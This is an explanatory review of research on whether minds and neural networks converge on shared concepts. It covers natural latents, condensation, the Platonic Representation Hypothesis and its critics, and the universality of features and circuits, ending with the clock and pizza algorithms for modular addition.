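Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses determines it. To see why, suppose Bob's latent did not determine the temperature, so that one of its values was compatible with both 20 and 30 degrees. Once we fix that value, mediation makes the two halves independent, so the left half would sometimes be at 20 degrees while the right was at 30. But by redundancy, the two halves always give the same temperature, so Bob's latent must determine it. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the idea as the claim that a mediator contains essentially all the information the two parts have in common. That includes anything we can learn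 from each part separately.

If Bob's latent is also natural, the proof works in both directions, so the two latents contain the same information, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The paper also proves that no other conditions give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of the left half as his latent, which mediates trivially because once we know the left half, examining it again tells us nothing more about the right. For the guarantee to cover this choice, Alice's latent must be one that can be determined from the left half alone. Bob could also use the right half, so her latent must be determinable from that alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

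This second proof assumes that Bob may use a very clumsy latent. If we knew he used only compact ones, weaker conditions might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell limit their claim to what holds "absent further constraints".

Real systems satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem also covers latents with small errors. In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for an unseen fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees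 that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

In this example, translation works in only one direction. Someone who thinks in terms of the bias can understand "mostly heads", but someone who knows only that a coin lands mostly heads can't tell whether its bias is 0.6 or 0.9.

### When natural latents exist

The theorem applies only if a natural latent exists, and many systems don't have one. Two things have an exact natural latent when they share something that can be determined with certainty from either one, and they are otherwise unrelated. For example, if two letters have the same company's letterhead but unrelated contents, the company is a natural latent for them.

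Now suppose two neighbours each carry an umbrella on half of all days, and they make the same choice 75 per cent of the time. All four combinations sometimes happen. If either neighbour's choice alone determined the latent, changing only one choice couldn't change the latent, because the other choice would still determine the same value. But we can get from any combination to any other by changing one choice at a time, so the latent must be the same for all four. A latent that never changes can't explain why the neighbours agree more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, so no exact natural latent exists here.

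The weather is a good concept and may well explain why two people are both carrying umbrellas, but one person's umbrella isn't enough to tell us what the weather is like. Two crowds of a thousand people would work much better, because we could get a good idea of the weather from the umbrellas in either crowd. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way for the same reason.

An approximate natural latent may also be good enough. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, consider two simple latents that are always available. One is constant, so it ignores the connection between the variables, and its error is the amount of information they share. The other copies one of the variables, and its error is our remaining uncertainty about that variable once we have seen the other. For two yes/no variables that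 are each "yes" half the time, the errors in bits are:

| How often the variables agree | Constant latent | Copy of one variable |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 |

In Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches, the better of these two was as good as any latent that fits the definition. When the neighbours agree 99 per cent of the time, "umbrella weather" is therefore a fairly good natural latent. When they agree 75 per cent of the time, the best option is to ignore the connection.

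How many natural latents the world contains is therefore a question about the world, and the theorem can't answer it.

### Having the information without the concept

Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't prove that different minds share a concept. If Bob's latent is the position and speed of every molecule in the left half of the container, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never have calculated a temperature and may have no use for one. The theorem about world models has a similar gap.

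Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised a related problem in a 2023 review of Wentworth's research on abstraction. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored Alice's concept in a form scrambled by such a function, his version would contain the same information as hers, but nobody could feasibly translate it back. Wentworth agreed that his results didn't address how minds represent their concepts, and said this had become his main subject. The 2025 theorem still doesn't address it, because it guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone could find it or carry it out.

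Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect minds to use natural latents. First, a natural latent contains only information that any mediator must contain, so it should suit a mind that must make predictions with limited capacity. Second, it contains everything we could recover from each part separately, so it should suit a mind that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs.

The paper presents these selection arguments as intuitions, not theorems. They are plausible for people, who can't keep track of individual molecules, but weaker for a machine with spare capacity, which could store a lot of detail alongside the summary or instead of it.

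### Do the predictions have to agree first?

The proof assumes that Alice and Bob start out with the same predictions about the two things in question. They don't need to agree about anything else, which makes the assumption less demanding. Two agents that have both studied gases for years, for example, probably make nearly the same predictions about a container of gas.

The assumption is least likely to be true when one mind is much more capable than the other. Someone who has never heard that the moon affects the tides will predict the moon and the tides separately. A sailor who knows about the connection needs a concept to explain it, and the other person's model doesn't have to contain anything that corresponds to that concept. A superintelligent machine would presumably notice many connections that people miss, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its concepts for those connections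 would match any of ours.

Wentworth (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, shows that two agents' predictions can be close without their concepts being close. Suppose somebody sends a million random bits down a line. Alice is almost certain that the line works, so she expects the message to arrive intact. Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and that the output will be unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2^50.

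Alice's natural latent is the whole message, because she thinks that both ends of the line reveal it, while Bob's is empty, because he thinks that the two ends have nothing in common. Yet their predictions are only about 50 bits apart on the usual measure of difference between probability distributions, which is tiny compared with a message of a million bits. So two minds can make predictions that are close by this measure and still form completely different concepts.

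Alice and Bob could settle their disagreement by sending one test message. If it arrived intact, Bob would have overwhelming evidence that the line works, and he would adopt Alice's view. Such disagreements are therefore more worrying when they concern parts of the world that neither agent can test, or that only one of them has observed.

### A flawed proof and its replacement

The 2025 paper defines a natural latent more strictly than Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work did. Under the 2025 definition, we must be able to work out the latent from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents deterministic. The earlier definition requires only that we learn no more about the latent from both parts together than from either part alone. They call latents that meet this definition stochastic.

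A stochastic natural latent can contain irrelevant noise. For example, it could combine the identity of the company that sent the two letters with the result of a coin toss that nobody saw. This combination satisfies the looser definition because we can learn the same thing about the company from either letter, and nothing about the toss from both. But Bob has no reason to include the toss in his model, so Alice can't be sure of translating her latent into his terms.

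When the conditions hold exactly, we can remove the noise from a stochastic natural latent to get a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that when the conditions hold approximately, a good stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one that is nearly as good. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their own, in which the deterministic latent's error was at most about nine times the stochastic one's. Harwood and Gillen tried to understand the proof and improve on that figure, but after about 20 hours of work they found a fatal flaw. One step replaced the latent with a new one, drawn at random using only what one of the two variables reveals about it. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had shown that this would increase the error by no more than a fixed multiple. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen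 found cases in which the increase has no such limit. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credits them with the discovery and proves that the step works under a different measure of error, but this didn't restore the original result.

Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In their searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They couldn't prove the conjecture, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might within a year or two.

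That forecast was about right. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof that he had produced in about a month with the help of language models. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, had verified it. The proof guarantees a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. Readers and their AI systems soon lowered this figure to 698 and then to 96, and one reader proved a version for any number of variables. The smallest possible figure can't be much below 2.

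The smaller this multiple is, the more useful the result. For two yes/no variables, either the constant latent or the copy always has an error of half a bit or less. A guarantee of 96 times the stochastic error is therefore informative only if that error is below about 0.005 bits, while a multiple of 2 would be informative for errors up to a quarter of a bit.

The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on this result, because its proof uses the deterministic definition throughout. The result is more useful for finding natural latents in data. Researchers can test for stochastic natural latents fairly easily, by looking for three variables such that any one of them accounts for the connection between the other two. If they find a close enough match, a deterministic natural latent must also exist, though the proof doesn't establish how often such matches occur.

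### Who chooses the parts?

Everything so far depends on dividing the world into parts, and Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that a different division can make a natural abstraction disappear.

Suppose two boats are always moored on the same bank of a river. If we describe the scene by giving each boat's position, we can work out the bank from either position, so the information about the bank is redundant. We could describe the scene just as completely by giving the point halfway between the boats and the distance from one to the other, but then we could work out the bank only from the halfway point.

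Wentworth replied that physics gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world. Things mostly affect what is near them, so it makes sense to treat separate regions of space as separate parts, and a mind's senses won't normally mix several distant regions together. Jenner was tentatively sceptical, because physicists often find it reasonable to describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. *Natural Latents* doesn't settle this, since it assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on some way of dividing up what they observe.

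Even if all minds divided the world in the same way, they might still need different summaries of it. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading. The mouse can ignore the movements of the cat's hairs, but a flea living among them can't. If useful concepts depend this much on the observer, it is hard to see why very different minds would form the same ones.

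A defender can answer that the mouse and the flea choose from the same stock of concepts, and that either could learn the other's if it needed them and was clever enough. In their review, Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that minds learn subsets of a common stock of concepts from the claim that any sufficiently general mind can learn the whole stock. Both claims could be true even if a machine mostly used concepts no person has ever needed. People might eventually be able to learn those concepts, but they wouldn't find familiar ones when they first looked inside the machine.

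Some familiar concepts are also hard to fit into the theory. One reader asked about the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, we can't learn from any one of them that there are three things, so "three" isn't redundant in the way that the temperature of a gas is. Yet any intelligent mind would presumably have some such concept. Another reader complained that the hypothesis is about "most" minds without specifying which minds count. If two systems didn't share a concept, a defender could treat them as exceptions.

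Chan, Lang and Jenner also checked one of Wentworth's early results, the telephone theorem, which he named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Information about the original message can only be lost along the way, so whatever survives an endless line must eventually pass from player to player almost perfectly. They confirmed the proof but noted that it concerns infinite distances, whereas most concepts, such as the speed of a gear, are useful only over limited distances.

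Wentworth accepted this criticism, and the error bounds in *Natural Latents* partly address it, since they apply to finite systems. He also accepted that he had overstated how close the claim about short summaries was to being proved. The telephone theorem shows that some information survives, but not that this information forms a short summary.

The reviewers also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that his priority was to get the theory right. *Natural Latents* relies on general observations. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have a short list of things it might mean. Researchers also find many recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and different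 networks seem to represent things in similar ways. These observations fit the hypothesis, but babies have much the same brains as the adults who teach them, and most of these networks learned from data that people produced.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that accounts for everything a group of observations have in common. Usually, though, some things are common to the whole group and others only to a few of its members. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is designed for such cases. Harwood (2026), in *Condensation*, introduces the theory through compression, in which the more structure data has, the fewer bits we need to describe it. Condensation also requires that we can look up any part of the data without reading much about the rest.

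Suppose we keep records for Ann, Ben and Carl. All three have the same postcode, which takes 5 bits. Ann and Ben also share a family name, which takes 10 bits, and Carl has a different one, also 10 bits. We can put the postcode on a note for all three people, Ann and Ben's family name on a note for the two of them, and Carl's family name on a note for him. To look up any one person, we read 15 bits, which is exactly the amount of information in that person's record.

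If we put the postcode and the first family name together on a note for everyone, we would have to read 25 bits to look up Carl. Eisenstat's theory scores each way of organising the notes by how many bits we would have to read for each possible selection of records. With a perfect condensation, we never have to read more bits than the selected records contain.

Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same data must agree in a certain sense. For any group of records, one agent's notes that apply to every record in the group, including any that also apply to other records, together determine the other agent's. In the example, any agent with a perfect condensation must have notes that apply to both Ann and Ben and together give their family name and postcode, and nothing else. The agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theorem, in which there is only one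 shared note.

Perfect condensation is possible only if each record on its own reveals everything on the notes that apply to it. Real data rarely meets this condition. If we plot the heights and weights of many animals of two species, the points will form two clusters, but a single animal shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is. Eisenstat therefore has a second theorem for imperfect condensations, which allows some of the information on one agent's notes to appear on neighbouring notes in the other agent's set.

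Condensation can describe a whole system of overlapping concepts, so it is a more realistic account of how a mind might be organised. But it still assumes that both agents divide the same observations up in the same way and assign them the same probabilities. It also assumes that they organise their knowledge to answer narrow questions efficiently. An agent that had to answer many such questions in limited time would have a reason to do this, but nobody has proved that training produces agents that do.

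## Are AI models converging on one representation of the world?

Besides proving theorems about shared concepts, researchers can measure how similar existing networks' representations are. The best-known claim from this work is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

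The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world. If networks get better at inferring the objects from the shadows, a network that learns from photographs and one that learns from text should end up with similar representations. This is a convergence claim, and Huh and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a system built for one narrow task, which might do better with shortcuts that no other system would use.

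### Comparing pictures with captions

We can't compare two networks' representations number by number, because one network may use 768 numbers for each input and the other 4,096, and numbers in the same position needn't be related. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents as similar. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption. For each pair, they found the ten other pictures closest to the picture in a vision model's representation, and the ten other captions closest to the caption in a language model's. If three of those ten captions belong to pictures among the ten, the pair scores 0.3. The average over all the pairs is the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

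Two unrelated networks would sometimes agree by luck. Each picture has 1,023 possible neighbours and the language model picks ten of them, so each of the vision model's choices has a 10 in 1,023 chance of matching. With k neighbours and n items, the chance level is

k / (n − 1)

The chance level here is 0.0098, or about one match for every ten pictures. The highest score in the study was 0.16, or 16 matches for every ten pictures. That is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

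The trend impressed people more than the score itself. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and agreement was also higher when the vision model was better. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Every network has many layers, each with its own representation of the input. Huh and colleagues didn't know in advance which layers, if any, would be similar, so for each pair of networks they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest similarity score. Much of the later criticism concerns this step.

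### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. For example, a single colour reading may be enough to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones, but not to name their varieties and spot diseases as well. Second, a larger network can compute more functions, so if one representation is best, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it. Third, training seems to favour simple solutions, which would make large networks less likely to use their spare capacity for complicated solutions of their own.

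These selection arguments are incomplete. Having many tasks narrows the choice of representation, but several representations might still serve all the tasks equally well. The argument about size assumes that there is one best representation, which is close to the conclusion it is meant to support.

There is also a mathematical version of the argument. It treats the world as a series of events, each with exactly one possible photograph and one possible description. No two events share a photograph or a description, so neither medium loses any information. A network learns to judge whether two photographs come from nearby moments. If it learns perfectly, the similarity it gives to photographs a and b is, apart from a constant,

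log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is how often the two come up close together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each comes up at all. Suppose a snowfall and a sledge ride each come up 1 per cent of the time. By chance, they would make up 0.01 per cent of nearby pairs. If they actually make up 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50. The ratio is the same for the two descriptions, because each description goes with exactly one photograph. A network that learns from text in this way will therefore arrive at the same similarities.

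The proof has to show that these networks learn nothing except the ratios, so it isn't circular. But its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that no information gets lost, which makes photographs and text two notations for the same data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real media aren't like this, since words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. They suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs share information, and they found that more detailed captions raised the score.

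Colours are a favourable case, because both photographs and text contain a lot of information about which colours occur together. The researchers derived one map of colours from photographs and others from text, and all of them roughly matched people's judgements of how similar colours are.

Later proofs replace some of these assumptions. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another. They prove that networks trained separately on different media learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the media show the same world and each training pair relates the same states of it. Like the 2024 argument, their proof does not establish how closely real training data meets these conditions.

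*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves the hypothesis for a simplified kind of network in which most of the layers only multiply and add. But it finds that most of the settings with the lowest possible error don't have the shared representation. Such a network can therefore do its task as well as possible without it, so any convergence depends on which of the equally good settings training reaches.

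### Bigger networks can look more alike by accident

Several studies in 2026 re-examined the evidence, mostly with the same 1,024 pictures and many of the same networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked whether the similarity rises only because better networks tend to be bigger.

Their main target was a popular global measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It takes every pair of items, however far apart, and compares how similar they are in one network with how similar they are in the other. The neighbour score is a local measure because it depends only on which items are close together.

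Bigger networks describe each input with more numbers. When two unrelated networks are compared on only a thousand or so inputs, these longer descriptions produce more accidental matches, which raises their CKA. Bigger networks also have more layers. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs of layers to choose from, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the best chance match will usually be better between the bigger networks.

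Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had a random one. They then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that shuffled data would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

(raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. This can change which networks seem most alike. Suppose a small pair of networks has a raw CKA of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2, while a large pair has 0.5 and 0.4. The large pair looks more alike at first, but the calibrated scores are 0.25 for the small pair and 0.17 for the large one.

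They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlations for other global measures fell similarly. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85, partly because its chance level depends only on k and n, not on the size of the network. Further checks suggested that distances didn't match even between nearby items. For example, a picture's nearest neighbours might be a harbour and a beach in both networks, but at different distances.

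Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on which items are neighbours. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances between items must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. They add that no similarity measure can be checked against a known true value, so a missing trend is a lack of evidence for global convergence rather than evidence against it.

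### How close are the neighbours?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questions the neighbour score. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the closest match may not be very close. If the collection contains just two cars, the vision model and the language model will probably both match each car with the other. In a collection of millions, the vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle while the language model picks a caption that names the same make of car, and both are good matches.

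To test this, the researchers kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. So networks can agree on close neighbours among millions of items, but vision models mostly don't agree with language models.

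The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1 per cent of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. Among a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with vision models on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did agree more on the nearest 1 per cent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original trend reflected agreement on broad categories. For example, vision and language models both group cars together, but they differ on which cars are most alike.

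Captions also leave things out, which might explain the gap. To test this, the researchers wrote captions of different lengths for pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and compared the agreement between a vision model and a language model with the agreement between two vision models. The vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level for two vision models by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by a stricter measure that ranks all the distances. Agreement rose with longer captions but stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words.

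One of their results doesn't quite fit the contrast between broad agreement and detailed disagreement. When they ranked distances only among pictures of the same class, agreement was 77 to 85 per cent of the level for two vision models, and when they compared only class averages, it was about 84 per cent. So on this test, the networks agreed about as well on the details within a class as on the broad layout, and much of the disagreement must lie in how the two fit together.

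### Is the trend levelling off?

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend held for newer models. They tested 55 language models, including many newer ones, on the original 1,024 items. When they measured capability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. The line did somewhat better when they measured capability by common sense or text prediction, the kinds of measure that the 2024 study had mainly used.

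Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the captions are largely to blame. Wikipedia captions are often short and uninformative, and a place name alone gives a language model little information about the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with DINOv3, a newer vision model, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so the correlation probably depends on how well a caption describes the picture rather than on how long it is.

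This is good evidence that the trend hasn't stopped. However, the trend doesn't hold for every ability, because agreement had no significant link with scores on a school mathematics test. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their result concerns the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues already accept. Even with good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

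### Shared relations without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of which items are near each other with global measures of distance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, so the global trend might have faded because the measures were global or because they involved distances.

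Separating these explanations requires a global measure that ignores distances. One such measure compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every item, like the shortest road network that joins a group of towns. Two models agree to the extent that their trees contain the same links, regardless of length. In the same 204 pairs of models, every pair shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. The results correlated closely with the neighbour score (0.968).

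You and colleagues then counted a shared neighbour or link for less if the two networks disagreed about its length. Its weight was

exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ )

where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths, after adjustment for each network's overall scale, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 and 0.39 when τ is 0.1. When τ is 0.01, the weight is less than 0.0001. At that level, only about 6 per cent of the original agreement remained, for neighbours and for trees alike.

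A stricter test always lowers the score, and this one is strict enough to reject almost any two imperfect measurements. As the test became stricter, scores also rose less with model size, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on relations, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. They found the same pattern when they compared video with text.

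### One set of networks, several standards

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies seem to conflict because they use different standards for agreement between networks. If two networks agree on every distance between items, they must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours and on the spanning tree. But they can agree on neighbours and still have different distances. The Platonic hypothesis claims that networks agree on distances, the most demanding of these standards, but the evidence for it comes from one of the least demanding.

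Shi and colleagues also show that matches between spanning trees mostly reflect local structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests these links made up about 88 per cent of those that a vision model and a language model shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance would explain, but larger models did not clearly share more of them. The evidence that models converge on global relations is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they converge on neighbours.

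Most importantly, they find that calibration can itself remove a global trend. Each threshold comes from the best score over all pairs of layers in the shuffled data, so the layers with the highest chance level largely determine it. In a large network, those may not be the layers that really resemble the other network, so one layer unusually prone to accidental matches can lower the whole network's calibrated score. The table shows how closely CKA with vision models followed size in four families of language models. A value of 1 means that CKA always rose with size, and −1 means that it always fell.

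| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results undermine the main evidence against global convergence without providing much evidence for it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so CKA would rise steadily with size by chance one time in six.

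The results also depend on how the numbers are prepared. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme values before making comparisons, because networks of this type often produce a few huge numbers that can swamp the rest. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends are 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score with trimming, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. There is a good reason to trim, but it is uncomfortable that even the neighbour trend, which had survived calibration, can depend on it.

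Shi and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the lower neighbour scores in larger collections. Ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from comparing the networks at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues would agree, since they wanted a finer comparison. But in Shi and colleagues' own tests, vision and language models did worse at that scale than other pairs. Each time the collection doubled, the score fell by about a third for a vision model paired with a language model, by about 14 per cent for two vision models, and by less than 1 per cent for language models that differed only in their random starting points.

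### What would settle the dispute?

Most of these researchers would accept that the broad neighbourhoods in vision and language models match far more than chance would explain. They disagree about whether better models will also converge on fine detail and on distances across the whole collection, as the Platonic hypothesis implies.

Better captions would remove one source of confusion. Five people will describe the same picture in five different ways, so a single caption is a noisy record of it. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, uses several captions of each scene to estimate how much this noise lowers CKA:

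measured CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of pictures × reliability of captions

If two networks would have an agreement score of 0.5 with unlimited captions, the score measured with one caption is 0.3 when that caption has a reliability of 0.6 and the picture is the same every time. On a set of video clips, Kutlu used two captions per clip to predict the score from averaging up to 18, and the predictions were off by no more than 0.004 on average.

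The correction can change which networks seem most alike. With single captions, a tiny text model agreed with a vision model more than any of the seven-billion-weight language models did. After correction, it fell behind the Pythia family on the video clips. Within that family, larger models had lower measured CKA, largely because their representations depended more on a caption's wording. A trend in the raw scores may therefore come from sensitivity to wording rather than from how the networks represent the scene. Even the corrected value reflects only what people tend to write about a scene, not everything in it.

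A convincing test would fix the layers, the way the numbers are prepared and the measure of agreement before anyone saw the results. It would use several good captions for each picture, collections of several sizes, and networks whose width and depth vary separately. It would also compare increasingly capable vision and language models, since keeping the same vision model may limit how high the agreement can go. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, agreement between vision and language models should steadily approach agreement between two models of the same kind, even when measured on the nearest few neighbours among millions. If the gap stays the same while both kinds of model improve, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

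A defender could still blame the gap on captions that leave too much out. This reply is fair only if the defender says in advance how much detail would be enough, because otherwise no result could count against the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing descriptions by turning pictures into text and back to see how much survives. If a description is good enough to reconstruct the picture, it can't have left out much, and any remaining disagreement would have to come from the networks.

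### What is a representation about?

Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever you see a dog, and also when you see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse is a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or badly lit horse", and the horse isn't a mistake.

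Two networks that place the same photographs together raise a similar problem. Both might be responding to dogs, to fur or to the lawns where people tend to photograph their dogs, and their similarity score would be high in each case. Landau and Keren favour theories in which a representation's content depends on its job in the larger system. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a system can acquire such jobs by learning from success and failure, so a neural network could in principle have representations in this full sense. To find out what those representations are about, researchers would have to trace how the rest of the network uses them, for example by studying its individual features and circuits.

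This objection applies to the claim that networks are recovering the structure of reality. It is weaker against the modest claim that they learn similar statistics from their data, as Landau and Keren accept. But it still matters to anyone hoping to find human concepts in a network, because two networks can group the same things together for reasons no person would recognise.

### A test on networks that predict and plan

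Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied systems that use their representations to act. Each system had a fixed vision model, which turned images into numbers, and a predictor, which learned how those numbers would change after an action. A planner used the predictions to choose actions in simple simulated tasks, such as getting through a maze, pushing an object or moving a rope. The researchers paired different vision models with predictors that had the same design and training goal.

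At first, training usually made the predictors less alike than the vision models that supplied their inputs. Many later grew more alike again, so their similarity wasn't simply inherited from the vision models. The researchers also used a small trained adapter to join layers from one predictor to layers from another, and several combinations could still plan nearly as well as the originals. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that one system can use another's representations.

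The convergence occurred only among systems whose vision models were transformers, the design behind most current language models. A system with an older kind of vision model, called ResNet, remained different throughout. It did badly on several tasks, so it may not have been capable enough to converge, but it succeeded in the maze 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for three systems whose representations were among the most alike. At least for that simple task, a system could plan just as well with a differently arranged representation.

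## Do separately trained networks learn the same features and algorithms?

Similarity scores compare how two networks arrange a set of inputs. They don't show whether the networks detect the same features in those inputs or do the same calculations with them. Researchers have to examine the networks' individual parts to find that out.

The best-known claim about what separately trained networks will learn is the universality hypothesis, proposed in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It says that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature here is something in the input that part of a network responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

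They had studied one image network, InceptionV1, in great detail. They gave seven kinds of evidence that some of its neurons detect curves, and rebuilt the curve detectors by setting the weights by hand. They had much less evidence that other networks have the same features. They had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in several networks, and called this evidence "anecdotal". Like Landau and Keren, they warned that correlations alone aren't enough to distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector.

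### Two ways to add hours

The hypothesis is easier to test on tasks small enough that researchers can hope to work out everything a network does. They often use modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Most of the experiments wrap around at a larger number than 12, often 59.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that networks seem to learn for this task. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. In the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, the network then adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, the position of 1.

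In the pizza algorithm, the network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies 15 degrees clockwise from the top. For 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, it lies in the opposite direction. All the pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line, so the network can read the answer from the midpoint. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

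The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30 degrees on a 12-hour clock. The extra factor in the pizza score is 0.97 for 6 + 7, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7. Researchers can therefore test for the pizza algorithm by checking whether a network's confidence in its answer is lower when the two numbers are far apart on the clock. In one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

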